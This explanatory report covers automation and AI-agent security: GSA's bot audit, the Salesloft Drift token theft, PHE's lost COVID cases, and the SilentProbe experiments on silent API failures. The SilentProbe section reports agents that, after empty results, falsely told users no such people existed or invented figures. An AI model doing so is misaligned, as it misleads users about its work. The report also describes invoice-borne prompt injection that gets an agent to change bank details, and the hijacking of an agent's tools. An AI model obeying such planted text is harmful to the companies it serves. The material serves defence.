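GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but only partly with their finding. It objected most sharply to a background passage in which the auditors warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before the agency identified the problem.

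The auditors answered that the passage described a general risk and was not a finding. They had taken it from *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, which GSA had founded. The guide notes that a single automation can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, so flawed logic has a large effect that is laborious to undo. The auditors did not report testing GSA's controls against mass deletion, so the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted.

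GSA explained that a bot cannot delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". Even if this is true, it covers only part of the risk, because any bot that updates records has been programmed to overwrite old values. If such a bot reads from the wrong field, as in Brites's scenario, it will replace good values with bad ones. Unlike after a mass deletion, there will be no missing records for anyone to notice.

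The auditors found that people and bots had access that GSA could not account for, but they did not report a breach or any misuse of data. In its reply, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program*, GSA wrote that it had avoided "any RPA-related security incidents to date" and that it had been working without federal guidance in a new field. There may well have been no incidents, but a programme with no baseline monitoring or weekly log reviews would have missed some kinds, so GSA's statement is weaker evidence than it would be from an agency that had done these checks.

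### What GSA has fixed since

GSA has carried out some of the recommendations, but four of the seven were still open on 31 March 2026, according to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026). The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. GSA still had to reassess its bot policy, including monitoring, and set up a way to enforce it. It also had to review the security plans of all systems that bots use, once for missing bot accounts and once for outdated controls. It had moved the deadline for all four from July 2025 to the end of August 2026.

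The three closed recommendations concern new procedures. Two were to make security plans part of each bot's approval, which reverses the earlier downgrade to "suggested actions". The third was to create a proper process for removing custodians' and developers' access. GSA therefore seems to have better rules for new bots, but as of March it had not finished checking the systems its existing bots were using.

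In June 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General concluded in its *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) that GSA had taken appropriate action on the 2023 audit of claimed savings and needed to do nothing more. The review covers only that audit, and the office published no such review of the security audit between June and 9 September 2026.

### From bots to agents

Most of the GSA case also applies to AI agents, because it is about accounts, which work the same way whatever program uses them. A company has to know which accounts its agents hold and who will close them, just as GSA had to with its bots.

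Unneeded permissions are a greater risk with agents than with scripted bots. A scripted bot uses only the permissions its script calls for. If its account can also release payments, that permission goes unused unless somebody changes the script or steals the login. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it may use any permission it has, including one that nobody remembered granting. GSA's assurance that a bot deletes nothing unless programmed to would mean little for an agent with permission to delete.

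Agents are also harder to monitor than bots. A bot that copies 200 invoices a night should read and write about the same amount each time, so a program can easily flag a night when it reads 20,000. An agent's normal range is wider, since it may open extra records to settle a doubtful case. An alert threshold based on that range would still catch the 20,000, but more unusual activity below that level would go unflagged.

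### Do companies know which accounts their agents have?

The best evidence from a source that isn't selling a product comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025, it examined a selected group of the largest ones. In a letter to the industry, APRA (2026) reported that these companies' management of identities and access had "not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It also found weak controls over how they retire AI systems, a problem GSA also had. APRA now expects every company it supervises to keep an inventory of its AI tools and uses. It gave no counts, and large banks probably manage access better than most companies do.

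The only available figures come from surveys. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed more than 500 security professionals for a 2026 report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 76% of organisations report growth in non-human accounts, and 74% already use AI agents or other automations that need credentials. The headline presents the first figure as a 76% increase in the accounts themselves, which is a different claim. SC Media's *Survey* reports that another 5% of security leaders did not know whether they had such systems. The question combines agents with older automation, so at most 74% reported using agents.

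The most direct evidence of how many organisations keep a list of their agents comes from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, carried out for Strata, which sells identity management software and so benefits from alarming results. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% had records that were not real-time, so roughly half had some kind of list. The survey covered 285 IT and security professionals, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, and people who answer a survey on this subject are probably more interested in it than most.

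A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their systems. Respondents would probably know this only if they had already found some, so the figure may depend as much on which enterprises have searched for such agents as on which have them.

A list of agents is also less useful when agents share accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for their agents. Suppose one agent creates suppliers, another releases payments, and both use the same account. Each agent looks harmless on the list, but either could create a supplier and pay it. The list needs a row for each account, with the systems it can enter, what it can read and write there, which agents use it, who owns it and when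 it should close. A simple query could then find every account that can both create a supplier and release a payment.

The list matters most in an emergency. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. But halting an agent does not close its accounts, just as disabling GSA's bots did not remove anyone's access to the systems the bots used. Someone who has stolen the agent's access tokens can keep using them after the agent is switched off, until the company revokes them, and the company can revoke only the tokens it knows about.

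## The Salesloft Drift breach: a connected chat agent and its access tokens

In August 2025 a thief used stolen access tokens to copy customer records from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought Drift the year before. The Record explains that companies usually connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of these conversations. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where sales and support staff keep customer records.

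Drift connected to Salesforce through a purpose-built integration, and Drift's AI played no part in the theft. The case is still relevant because an AI agent that moves data between systems often needs the same kind of access tokens, and may need more of them.

### How a token replaces a password

Websites used to ask people for their passwords to other services, store them and log in on their behalf, according to IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists. Such a website could see everything the person could see. Tokens let people grant more limited access, usually under a standard called OAuth.

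Suppose the company that buys the ventilation filters wants an outside vendor's agent to post its invoices. An administrator clicks "connect" on the vendor's website, and the browser opens the accounting system's login page. The administrator enters a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, on that page, so the vendor sees neither. The accounting system then lists the permissions, or scopes, that the vendor is requesting, such as reading supplier records and creating invoices. If the administrator approves, the accounting system sends the vendor a one-time code, which the vendor exchanges for two tokens.

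The vendor stores both tokens. It attaches the first, the access token, to every request. This token often expires within hours, and the vendor uses the second, the refresh token, to get new ones. The refresh token lasts much longer, sometimes until somebody revokes it. The accounting system checks only that the access token is valid and covers the request. It doesn't require a password or a second factor, because the agent may run when nobody is there to enter one.

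This convenience is also a weakness, because most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of this in a discussion of agents' credentials. The second factor protects the administrator's login but not the tokens issued after it.

### What the thief reached

The Hacker News (2025) reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either place, or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

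*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The thief queried records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases.

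Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to collect credentials. The thief searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud service and the data platform Snowflake. Customers sometimes paste login details into support cases when asking for help. A company could therefore lose control of a system it had never connected to Drift.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known export, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later Google corrected this, reporting that on 9 August the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to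 treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who had connected Drift only to their email had by then gone nearly three weeks without a warning.

Google told reporters that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, while The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed by September that they were affected. The number that lost data is probably between these figures, because some companies connected to Drift may have lost nothing, and some that lost data may not have announced it.

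### One store of keys

The theft reached so many companies because one vendor held access tokens for all of their systems. The chatbot did not malfunction or make a bad decision, and nobody tricked it. Attackers could have stolen the same tokens in the same way from a calendar tool or newsletter service that held them.

Suppose 700 companies each keep their own token, and each has an independent 1% chance of losing it each year. About seven will lose one in a typical year, and a year in which hundreds do is practically impossible. If a single vendor keeps all 700 tokens and has the same 1% chance of a break-in, the average is still seven a year, but all 700 are lost at once, about once a century on average. Each company's own risk is 1% either way, so no single customer has much reason to object. In practice, the vendor may guard its tokens better than a small company would, but it is also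 a much more attractive target.

An agent also concentrates access within a single company, because anyone who steals its tokens gets all of its permissions at once, as with GSA's bots.

### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

The thief in the Drift breach had to steal the tokens to use them, but an attacker may be able to misuse an AI agent's tokens without stealing them. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without permission to do something gets it done through a program that has permission. Language models are prone to it because they receive both instructions and data as text and do not reliably tell them apart.

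For example, an invoice might contain a sentence in small print telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. A built integration or an RPA bot would ignore the sentence or copy it into a comments field. An agent might obey it, using its own valid token for the accounting system. The sender, without an account at the company, would then have changed a record in one of its systems by sending text to another.

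Clerks also fall for fake letters about new bank details, so the fraud is old. But a fraudster has to fool each clerk separately, whereas a text that works on one copy of a popular agent will probably work on many others.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates the problem with a procurement agent. Its owner has given it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviewed the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent did everything under its own identity. In another example, someone outside the IT group asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also clean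 up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to. Both scenarios are invented, so they show how the problem works but not how common it is.

A chat agent on a public website is more exposed than one that reads invoices, because any visitor can write to it. The more the agent can do in the company's other systems, the more a visitor can gain by manipulating it.

### Keys that an agent comes across

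The attacker in the Drift breach searched support cases for keys. An agent that answers support cases reads the same text. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find "orphaned credentials", which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access.

Limiting the agent's own tokens does not solve this, because any key it finds has its own permissions. The company has to remove keys from its records and cancel them. Larsen and colleagues gave Drift's customers much the same advice, and recommended programs that scan for such keys.

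### Narrower tokens

The Drift case offers some evidence that narrow permissions limit the damage from a theft. In Google Workspace, the thief could reach only the accounts specifically set up to work with Drift. In Salesforce, the stolen tokens gave access to far more. A chatbot that records conversations with potential customers probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases.

Deciding which permissions an agent needs is harder. In a February 2026 draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, but left the question open. An owner tired of the agent stopping for lack of a permission will be tempted to grant them all.

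They also asked what happens when an agent combines data. An employee might be allowed to see both the staff holiday calendar and expense claims, but an agent that joins the two could work out who is having medical treatment. Each scope is harmless by itself, and neither system can detect the combination.

Under draft rules for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data, the agent's software should request only the scopes it needs, starting with any specified in the server's first reply. If that reply specifies none, the software should request every scope on the server's published list. The list is supposed to cover only basic functions, with the agent requesting more as needed, so the protection depends on whoever wrote the list having kept it short.

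### Tokens that expire sooner

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, which limit the damage from a leak. They help less if a thief also has the refresh token and can keep using it to get new access tokens.

One defense is to replace the refresh token each time it is used. If a thief and the rightful holder both present the same token, the login server can detect the theft on the second attempt and cancel the connection. The protocol requires this for "public" clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that cannot store a secret securely. A vendor like Drift runs on its own servers and would not normally count as a public client, so the requirement probably did not apply to it.

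Expiry also matters because revoking a token doesn't always work. AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, written for research networks, explains that a system can check a signed token without contacting its issuer. Unless the system takes extra measures, it may keep accepting a token that the issuer has revoked. If the token has a lifetime of one hour, a thief can use it for at most another hour, though that may be enough for a large export.

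NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless to anyone who can't prove they hold the key. This is safer than a bearer token, as long as the vendor doesn't store the key next to the token.

A company can also refuse requests from unfamiliar network addresses. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the theft, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Drift's servers had no obvious reason to use Tor, so a rule accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses would have blocked those requests. The thief might then have tried to send them from inside Drift's cloud environment, where Salesloft would have been more likely to notice.

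These measures make stolen tokens less useful, but none of them stops a confused deputy, which uses its own valid tokens from its usual address. MCP's rule that a server must accept only tokens issued for that server, and must not pass them on, has the same limit. It stops a thief from using a stolen email token in the accounting system, but an agent that properly holds a token for each system can still read an instruction in an email and carry it out in the accounts.

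### A separate identity for each agent

NIST reports that giving agents a person's own login has quickly become common, and the clinic in Schulz and colleagues' experiment did this too. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to keep a register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

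GSA's bots kept working whether or not anyone had listed them in the security plans, so an incomplete plan caused no inconvenience. Denying access to unlisted bots would have given the departments that wanted to use them a reason to get them listed.

Drift's connection had its own identity in Salesforce, which helped after the theft. Salesforce could cancel Drift's tokens without locking out any employees, and Google could tell companies which user's activity to look for in their logs. If the connection had used an employee's login, each company would have had to separate the thief's actions from the employee's. But the separate identity did not prevent the theft, because the thief's requests looked to Salesforce like Drift's.

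### Permission for one task

The six agencies recommend replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when a job is complete. They also want systems to check an agent's permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit a decision to grant access that was correct when the agent started but no longer is. NIST points to newer standards that allow much more detailed permissions than the usual scopes.

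In the invoice example, the agent might receive a token that lets it post one invoice, against one purchase order, for up to 1,240.50, within the next ten minutes. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the accounting system will refuse the change even if the agent tries to make it. Per-task permission is therefore the most promising of these remedies against a confused deputy.

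It is hard to decide what each task requires. If the agent writes its own request for permission, the hidden instruction can influence the request too. If a person approves every request, 200 invoices a day with two permissions each will require 400 approvals a day. NIST warns that too many requests lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

A program could instead work out the permission from the purchase order. Someone would first have to specify how invoices match orders, which price differences are acceptable and what to do when there is no order. That is much of the work of building an integration, so it is worth doing only for frequent transfers. Per-task permissions also do little to prevent semantic errors, since an agent with permission to post the right invoice can still charge it to the wrong account.

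The agencies' overall advice is stricter than any of these measures. In guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having people, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. A company following this advice might let an agent prepare invoices but would not let it release payments. It would also have to think hard before connecting an agent to a customer database, though many companies have presumably already connected one.

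### How far the standards have got

NIST is still working out how to apply identity standards to agents. Its February paper proposed a project to demonstrate this with commercially available products, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, but in November the demonstration was still only planned. That month, the project's web page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still carried an invitation to comment. The page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has replaced "AI" on the page). The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

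Work on tokens is further along. In September 2026, NIST published final guidelines on protecting them from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines advise US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026).

Companies do not need to wait for the rest. NIST considers the essential tools already available, such as narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise describes MCP's July 2026 authorisation changes as refinements of years-old ideas.

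Adoption is the weaker point, because the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) makes authorisation optional. A developer can follow the standard and still build a server that requires no token. Under the same version, programs that communicate with an agent locally rather than over the web should take their credentials from the computer's environment, which in practice often means a settings file. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in such files, where an agent could find them.

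## COVID-19 cases lost in a spreadsheet in England

In autumn 2020, Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures and passed them to contact tracers late. The loss went on for eight days because some files had grown too big for their spreadsheet format. The process was an ordinary automated file import with no AI in it, and nobody had misused any access.

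### From the laboratory to the contact tracers

The companies that analysed the swabs sent PHE their results as CSV files, according to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*. A CSV file is plain text with commas between the values, and it can be any length. An automated process copied the results into Excel templates and uploaded these to a central system. From there, positive cases were supposed to reach the contact tracing system and the dashboards that showed the daily figures. Contact tracers asked each infected person whom they had recently met, and told those contacts to stay at home.

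Nobody has explained publicly why the process needed Excel. The Conversation speculates that the templates suited PHE's older IT systems. If so, a spreadsheet was being used in place of a proper integration.

Digital Health (2020) reported that the templates used XLS, a format that dates from 1987 and that Microsoft replaced in 2007. An XLS sheet holds 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, and press reports put a template's capacity at about 1,400 cases, which implies about 47 rows per case. The newer format holds 1,048,576 rows, sixteen times as many, so switching to it would have raised the limit to about 22,400 cases with the same layout.

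When a file has a fixed limit, the losses grow much faster than the number of cases. If a laboratory sends 1,500 cases, a template that holds 1,400 loses 100 of them. If it sends 1,800, which is 20% more, the template loses 400. Public Health England's losses also grew quickly. According to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), 11,968 of the missing cases should have been reported from 30 September to 2 October, or about 4,000 a day, compared with fewer than 800 a day over the previous five days.

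### Missing rows or missing files?

The usual account is that Excel dropped the rows at the end of files that were too long. FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's version, in which a laboratory's CSV file lost every row beyond Excel's row limit when Public Health England loaded it.

In the official account, the old format was not the cause. Clark (2020), who chaired the House of Commons science committee, asked about the format and what certification the Excel-based system had received. Baroness Harding, the interim head of the National Institute for Health Protection, replied in a letter published by the UK Parliament that some Excel files had not been uploaded because they exceeded their "file size threshold". This suggests that whole files went missing. She did not mention any certification.

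In both accounts, the files were too large, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A shortened file is harder to detect than a missing one because it looks normal, whereas anyone with a list of expected files could notice that one was missing.

### Why nobody noticed for eight days

The data that did get through was valid. A system that receives 1,400 well-formed cases will accept them unless someone has set it to check for 2,000. The people who had tested positive couldn't raise the alarm either, because they all received their results as normal.

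The published totals were also believable, even with about two fifths of a day's cases missing. On 2 October the dashboard showed 6,968 new cases and left out another 4,786 that were due that day, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*.

PHE identified the fault overnight on 2 October and had sent all the missing cases to the contact tracers by 1am. Its statement did not explain how it found the fault, as the statistician Sheila Bird complained in comments published by the Science Media Centre. PHE may have noticed because so many cases were missing by then.

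PHE then began splitting large files into smaller ones, which prevents the same overflow but would not reveal records lost for another reason. Harding's letter mentioned a full review, a replacement system already on order and "a number of automated and manual checks" already in place. Evidently, none of those checks had caught the problem in its first week. Harold Thimbleby, commenting under Digital Health's article, argued that the real problem was a poorly tested system that did not detect its own errors, rather than Excel.

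### Did the error kill people?

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber saw that the accident had created a natural experiment. By chance, some parts of England had many more cases with delayed contact tracing than others. If the delays let the virus spread, those areas should have had more infections afterwards.

PHE had not published the missing cases by area, so Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, reconstructed them from old versions of the dashboard. For each district *i*, they added up the cases that appeared only after the correction:

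*M*ᵢ = Σ (final count for day *d* − count known on 2 October for day *d*)

Here *d* is the test date, from 20 to 27 September. Nearly all of those results should have been in the figures by 2 October. The method found 7,242 late cases, fewer than half the official number.

Fetzer and Graeber then compared 315 districts before and after the error, allowing for how fast the epidemic was already growing in each. In a stricter version, they paired districts with similar epidemics. For example, Adur and Watford were a close match, but Adur had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.44.

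An earlier version of *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021) estimated, at its most cautious, that each late case led to about 17.5 extra infections and 0.21 extra deaths over six weeks. For 7,242 late cases, that gives roughly 127,000 infections and 1,500 deaths. Its main model gave about 25 infections and 0.33 deaths per late case. The 90% interval for extra infections runs from 13% to 40% of the nearly 600,000 infections detected in those weeks. The paper also warned against taking the sizes of these effects at face value, because infections spread between districts and epidemics do not grow linearly. The published version estimated that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than late tracing.

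Johns Hopkins' *Does contact tracing work?* calls the evidence strong but questions the size of the effect. An infected person was likely to have only about three contacts outside the household, so 25 extra infections per late case would require implausibly high rates of both infection and successful tracing.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes*, had the list of affected records that Fetzer and Graeber lacked. They compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 unaffected cases from about the same days, following each group's named contacts and those contacts' own contacts. Tracing took three days longer on average in the delayed group. The harm was clearest among the contacts' own contacts outside the household, where 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. The delayed group had 1,388 such people, so the difference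 amounts to about 28 recorded infections. Findlater and colleagues found no significant increase in hospital admissions or deaths.

The study by Findlater and colleagues could have missed some harm. It covers only contacts whom people named, and deaths were too rare to rule out a small increase. The backlog may also have slowed tracing for everyone. Fetzer and Graeber report that the share of contacts reached within 24 hours fell from over 80% to just over 60%. If tracing slowed for the other cases too, comparing the two groups would hide part of the harm. Some of Findlater's colleagues also worked for the UK Health Security Agency, PHE's successor, which had an interest in the effect being small.

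Even so, 28 recorded infections are far fewer than 127,000. The error probably had a much smaller effect than Fetzer and Graeber estimated, and it has not been shown to have caused the 1,500 deaths. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a later review, rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive overall.

### Genes that turn into dates

Spreadsheet software can also damage data without losing any rows. Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene name MARCH1 becomes Mar-01. Because biologists often publish lists of genes as Excel files with their papers, this is one of the few format errors whose frequency anyone has measured.

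*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* surveyed 18 journals from 2005 to 2015 and found gene name errors in 704 (19.6%) of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, expected the problem to shrink after that warning. They scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 (30.9%). Part of the increase comes from better detection, since their software also recognised genes that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, its internal form for dates. But they found no sign of improvement after 2016.

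*Gene Updater*, a paper presenting a correction tool, reports a smaller check that found date errors in 28 of 81 files (34.6%) that contained gene names and were published in June 2022. This check counted files instead of papers, so it does not extend the trend. The tool repaired 78.6% of the affected files. It failed on files that contained Mar-01 or Mar-02 without a description of the gene, because Mar-01 could have been either MARCH1 or MARC1. No program can separate two different values that have been converted to the same one without more information.

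It is better to stop Excel from converting gene names to dates than to repair the names afterwards. The committee that names human genes has renamed many of the affected ones (MARCH1 is now MARCHF1), and Microsoft has added a setting to Excel that turns the conversion off. Neither change repairs the files that researchers have already published.

### What a reconciliation would have caught

PHE could have caught its loss on the first day by reconciling the number of cases sent with the number imported. Suppose a laboratory sends a file of 2,000 cases along with a separate note of that number. After the import, a program counts the cases from that file in the central system. If Excel has cut off the bottom rows, the count will be about 1,400. If the whole file has failed to upload, as Harding's letter suggests happened, the count will be zero. In both cases the mismatch triggers an alert,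 even if nobody foresaw the row limit.

The first count has to come from the original CSV file. If PHE had compared the Excel template with the central system, it could have found 1,400 cases in both and concluded that none were missing. Comparing counts file by file is also better than comparing them day by day. Results normally arrive gradually, with 94% to 96% of cases reported within five days of the test, so the daily totals of tests taken and cases reported would differ even if no cases had been lost.

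A count shows only that the right number of records arrived. For invoices, a company can also check a control total, the sum of the amounts in a batch. If the purchasing system sends four invoices, for 1,240.50, 310.00, 95.20 and 2,000.00, the control total is 3,645.70.

| What goes wrong | Records received | Total received | Which check catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last invoice disappears | 3 | 1,645.70 | Both |
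| 310.00 becomes 31.00 | 4 | 3,366.70 | Control total |
| Supplier 00417 becomes 417 | 4 | 3,645.70 | Neither |
| Two invoices swap amounts | 4 | 3,645.70 | Neither |

The gene errors resemble the error in the supplier number because a name changes while the list keeps its length and all its measurements. To catch these errors, a program has to compare each record field by field, using an identifier that both systems share. This takes more work because the program has to treat 1.240,50 and 1240.50 as the same amount but 00417 and 417 as different suppliers. Even then, the comparison will miss semantic errors.

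An AI agent moving the same files could lose rows in the same way if it used a tool that has a row limit or returns only the first part of a long file. But it can also run the reconciliation cheaply if told to. It should write a short program to count the records and add up the amounts, because reading 94,000 rows itself would be slower, more expensive and less reliable. Its instructions should also require it to stop and alert a person when the figures differ, rather than load the 1,400 cases it has and report success.

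## Experiments on agents that receive wrong data without an error message

Reconciliation works when somebody knows how many records should arrive. An agent searching an unfamiliar system rarely has that number, so it has little to compare the result with. SilentProbe (2026), a study of how commercial APIs respond to requests they cannot interpret, shows the problem in four calls to one people-search service.

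A search for "vp" returned 28,417 records, and a search for "vice_president" returned none. Another search, which wrote a range with a hyphen where the service expects a comma (for example, 51-200 instead of 51,200), returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search with no range. None of the four calls produced an error message. A person would doubt that a large database of professionals contained no vice presidents, but the empty reply looks like any other valid result to a program.

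### Three calls to find a silent failure

SilentProbe looked for such failures by comparing three calls that differed in only one parameter (a field in the request). The first call used a value that the service accepts. The second used an altered version of that value, such as a synonym, a plural or a hyphen in place of a comma. The third left the parameter out.

| Result of the altered call | What it indicates |
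|---|---|
| An error message | The service rejected the value openly |
| The same records as the accepted value | The service understood the alteration |
| No records, although the accepted value finds some | Silent empty result |
| The same records as with no parameter | Silent drop: the service ignored the value |
| Some other set of records | Silent coercion: the service treated the value as a different one |

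Suppose an agent has to copy unpaid invoices from the purchasing system to the accounting system. It searches for the status "unpaid", but the purchasing system uses "open". If the purchasing system silently returns an empty result, the agent copies nothing and reports that there was nothing to copy. If the system silently drops the filter, the agent receives every invoice the company has ever had and may post old ones for a second payment. If the system silently coerces the filter to a valid status, the agent might receive only the drafts.

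The comparison works only if the parameter normally changes the result. The team tried 135 parameters and set aside 42 that made no difference even with an accepted value. The service may always ignore some of these, so the study probably undercounts silent drops. For another 22, the service rejected the supposedly valid value, which left 71 parameters.

### Rules that a program can check

The team then scored 219 altered calls to the services of 27 vendors. Silent failures depended on where the vendor had written the rule for the parameter. Some rules were machine-checkable because the schema listed the accepted values or set a pattern or limit, while others appeared only as a sentence in the description. Excluding calls that the service understood anyway, silent failures occurred in 0 of 111 cases with machine-checkable rules and 44 of 61 cases with rules described only in prose.

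All the calls went through Monid, a platform that checks requests against the published schema before passing them to the vendor. Monid's checker raised 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The zero therefore shows that the checker enforces the published schema, but not that vendors with strict schemas run better services. The 44 of 61 is more informative, because those requests passed the check and failed at the vendor.

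Monid's error messages were also more useful than the vendors' own. They named the faulty parameter and listed its accepted values, so an agent could correct its request. The vendors' messages read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which left the agent to guess what was wrong.

To find out how common unchecked rules are, the team audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, and 7.5% had a list of accepted values. The other 84.8% are not necessarily dangerous, since some fields, such as a person's name, don't need a list of accepted values. A better indication is that 40.1% of the documents described at least one rule in prose that their schema left out.

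The most troublesome kind of rule, a fixed vocabulary that appears only in prose, affected 0.3% of the public parameters, compared with 2.4% on Monid. The team's explanation is that programs generate many public schemas from source code, which already contains the list of allowed values, while people write descriptions for agents by hand. If so, interfaces made specially for agents may have more of this problem than ordinary ones.

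The calls were read-only and cost at most two cents each, so the services are not a random sample of what companies use. SilentProbe also discloses its authors' affiliation with the organisation that runs Monid. However, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found the same behaviour without going through Monid. They sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs, and ten ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 matches when the correct number was 4,225.

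### Searching for engineers

SilentProbe next tested twelve models on ordinary search tasks. One service had a parameter for a person's department, and its description listed only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive". When asked to find engineers or human resources staff, the models sent words such as "engineering" and "human_resources". The service accepted these words without an error but matched them to nobody. The models failed this way in all 88 attempts.

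The models did far better when the description spelled out the vocabulary, failing in only 9 of 178 attempts. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they correctly sent `valid` all 23 times. They could translate an everyday word into the service's word if they could see the latter somewhere.

In 192 further runs, the models continued until they gave the user an answer, and 94 of these runs ended with an empty result. The agent tried another value in 11 of the 94 (12%), and its guesses were reasonable but never right. One model looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records.

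In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it said so without hedging. In 12% it invented a figure, such as five to seven million engineers. The same models did not claim that people were absent when they received real records, so the empty results caused those claims.

The team counted a failure as detected only if the agent tried again, which probably understates how often the agents suspected a problem. One agent reported zero engineers but mentioned that the department filter might need a different value. It had a good idea of what was wrong but left the problem to a user who could not see the request.

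The team fixed this by adding the list of accepted departments to the schema, and failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. All the models that had failed improved in the same way, regardless of price or size, which is strong evidence that the interface caused the failures.

But the zero means only that every call used an accepted word, which may still be the wrong one. None of the department terms that the team recovered means engineering. A model looking for engineers may use `it` or `product` instead, and the service will return many people, some of whom are not engineers. The schema fixes the format, but the model still has to choose a term by its meaning, and somebody has to check that choice.

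### A used car instead of a certified one

One car-sales service's description listed a car's condition as "used or new", but the service also accepted `cpo`, for "certified pre-owned", meaning a used car that comes with an inspection and a guarantee. When asked for certified cars, the models sent the wrong value, `used`, all 23 times and received 21 plausible cars.

SilentProbe calls this a semantic downgrade, meaning that the agent weakens the request to the nearest thing the documented vocabulary can express. The three-call comparison cannot detect it, because the request is valid and the service answers it correctly. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can see the mistake. An invoice agent would make the same kind of mistake if it filed a disputed invoice as "open" because it knew of no status for disputes.

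Adding `cpo` to a list in the schema reduced downgrades from 23 of 179 attempts to 0 of 176. This worked because the service had a category for certified cars. Without one, a complete list would not have helped, and the agent would have had to tell the user that it had substituted something else.

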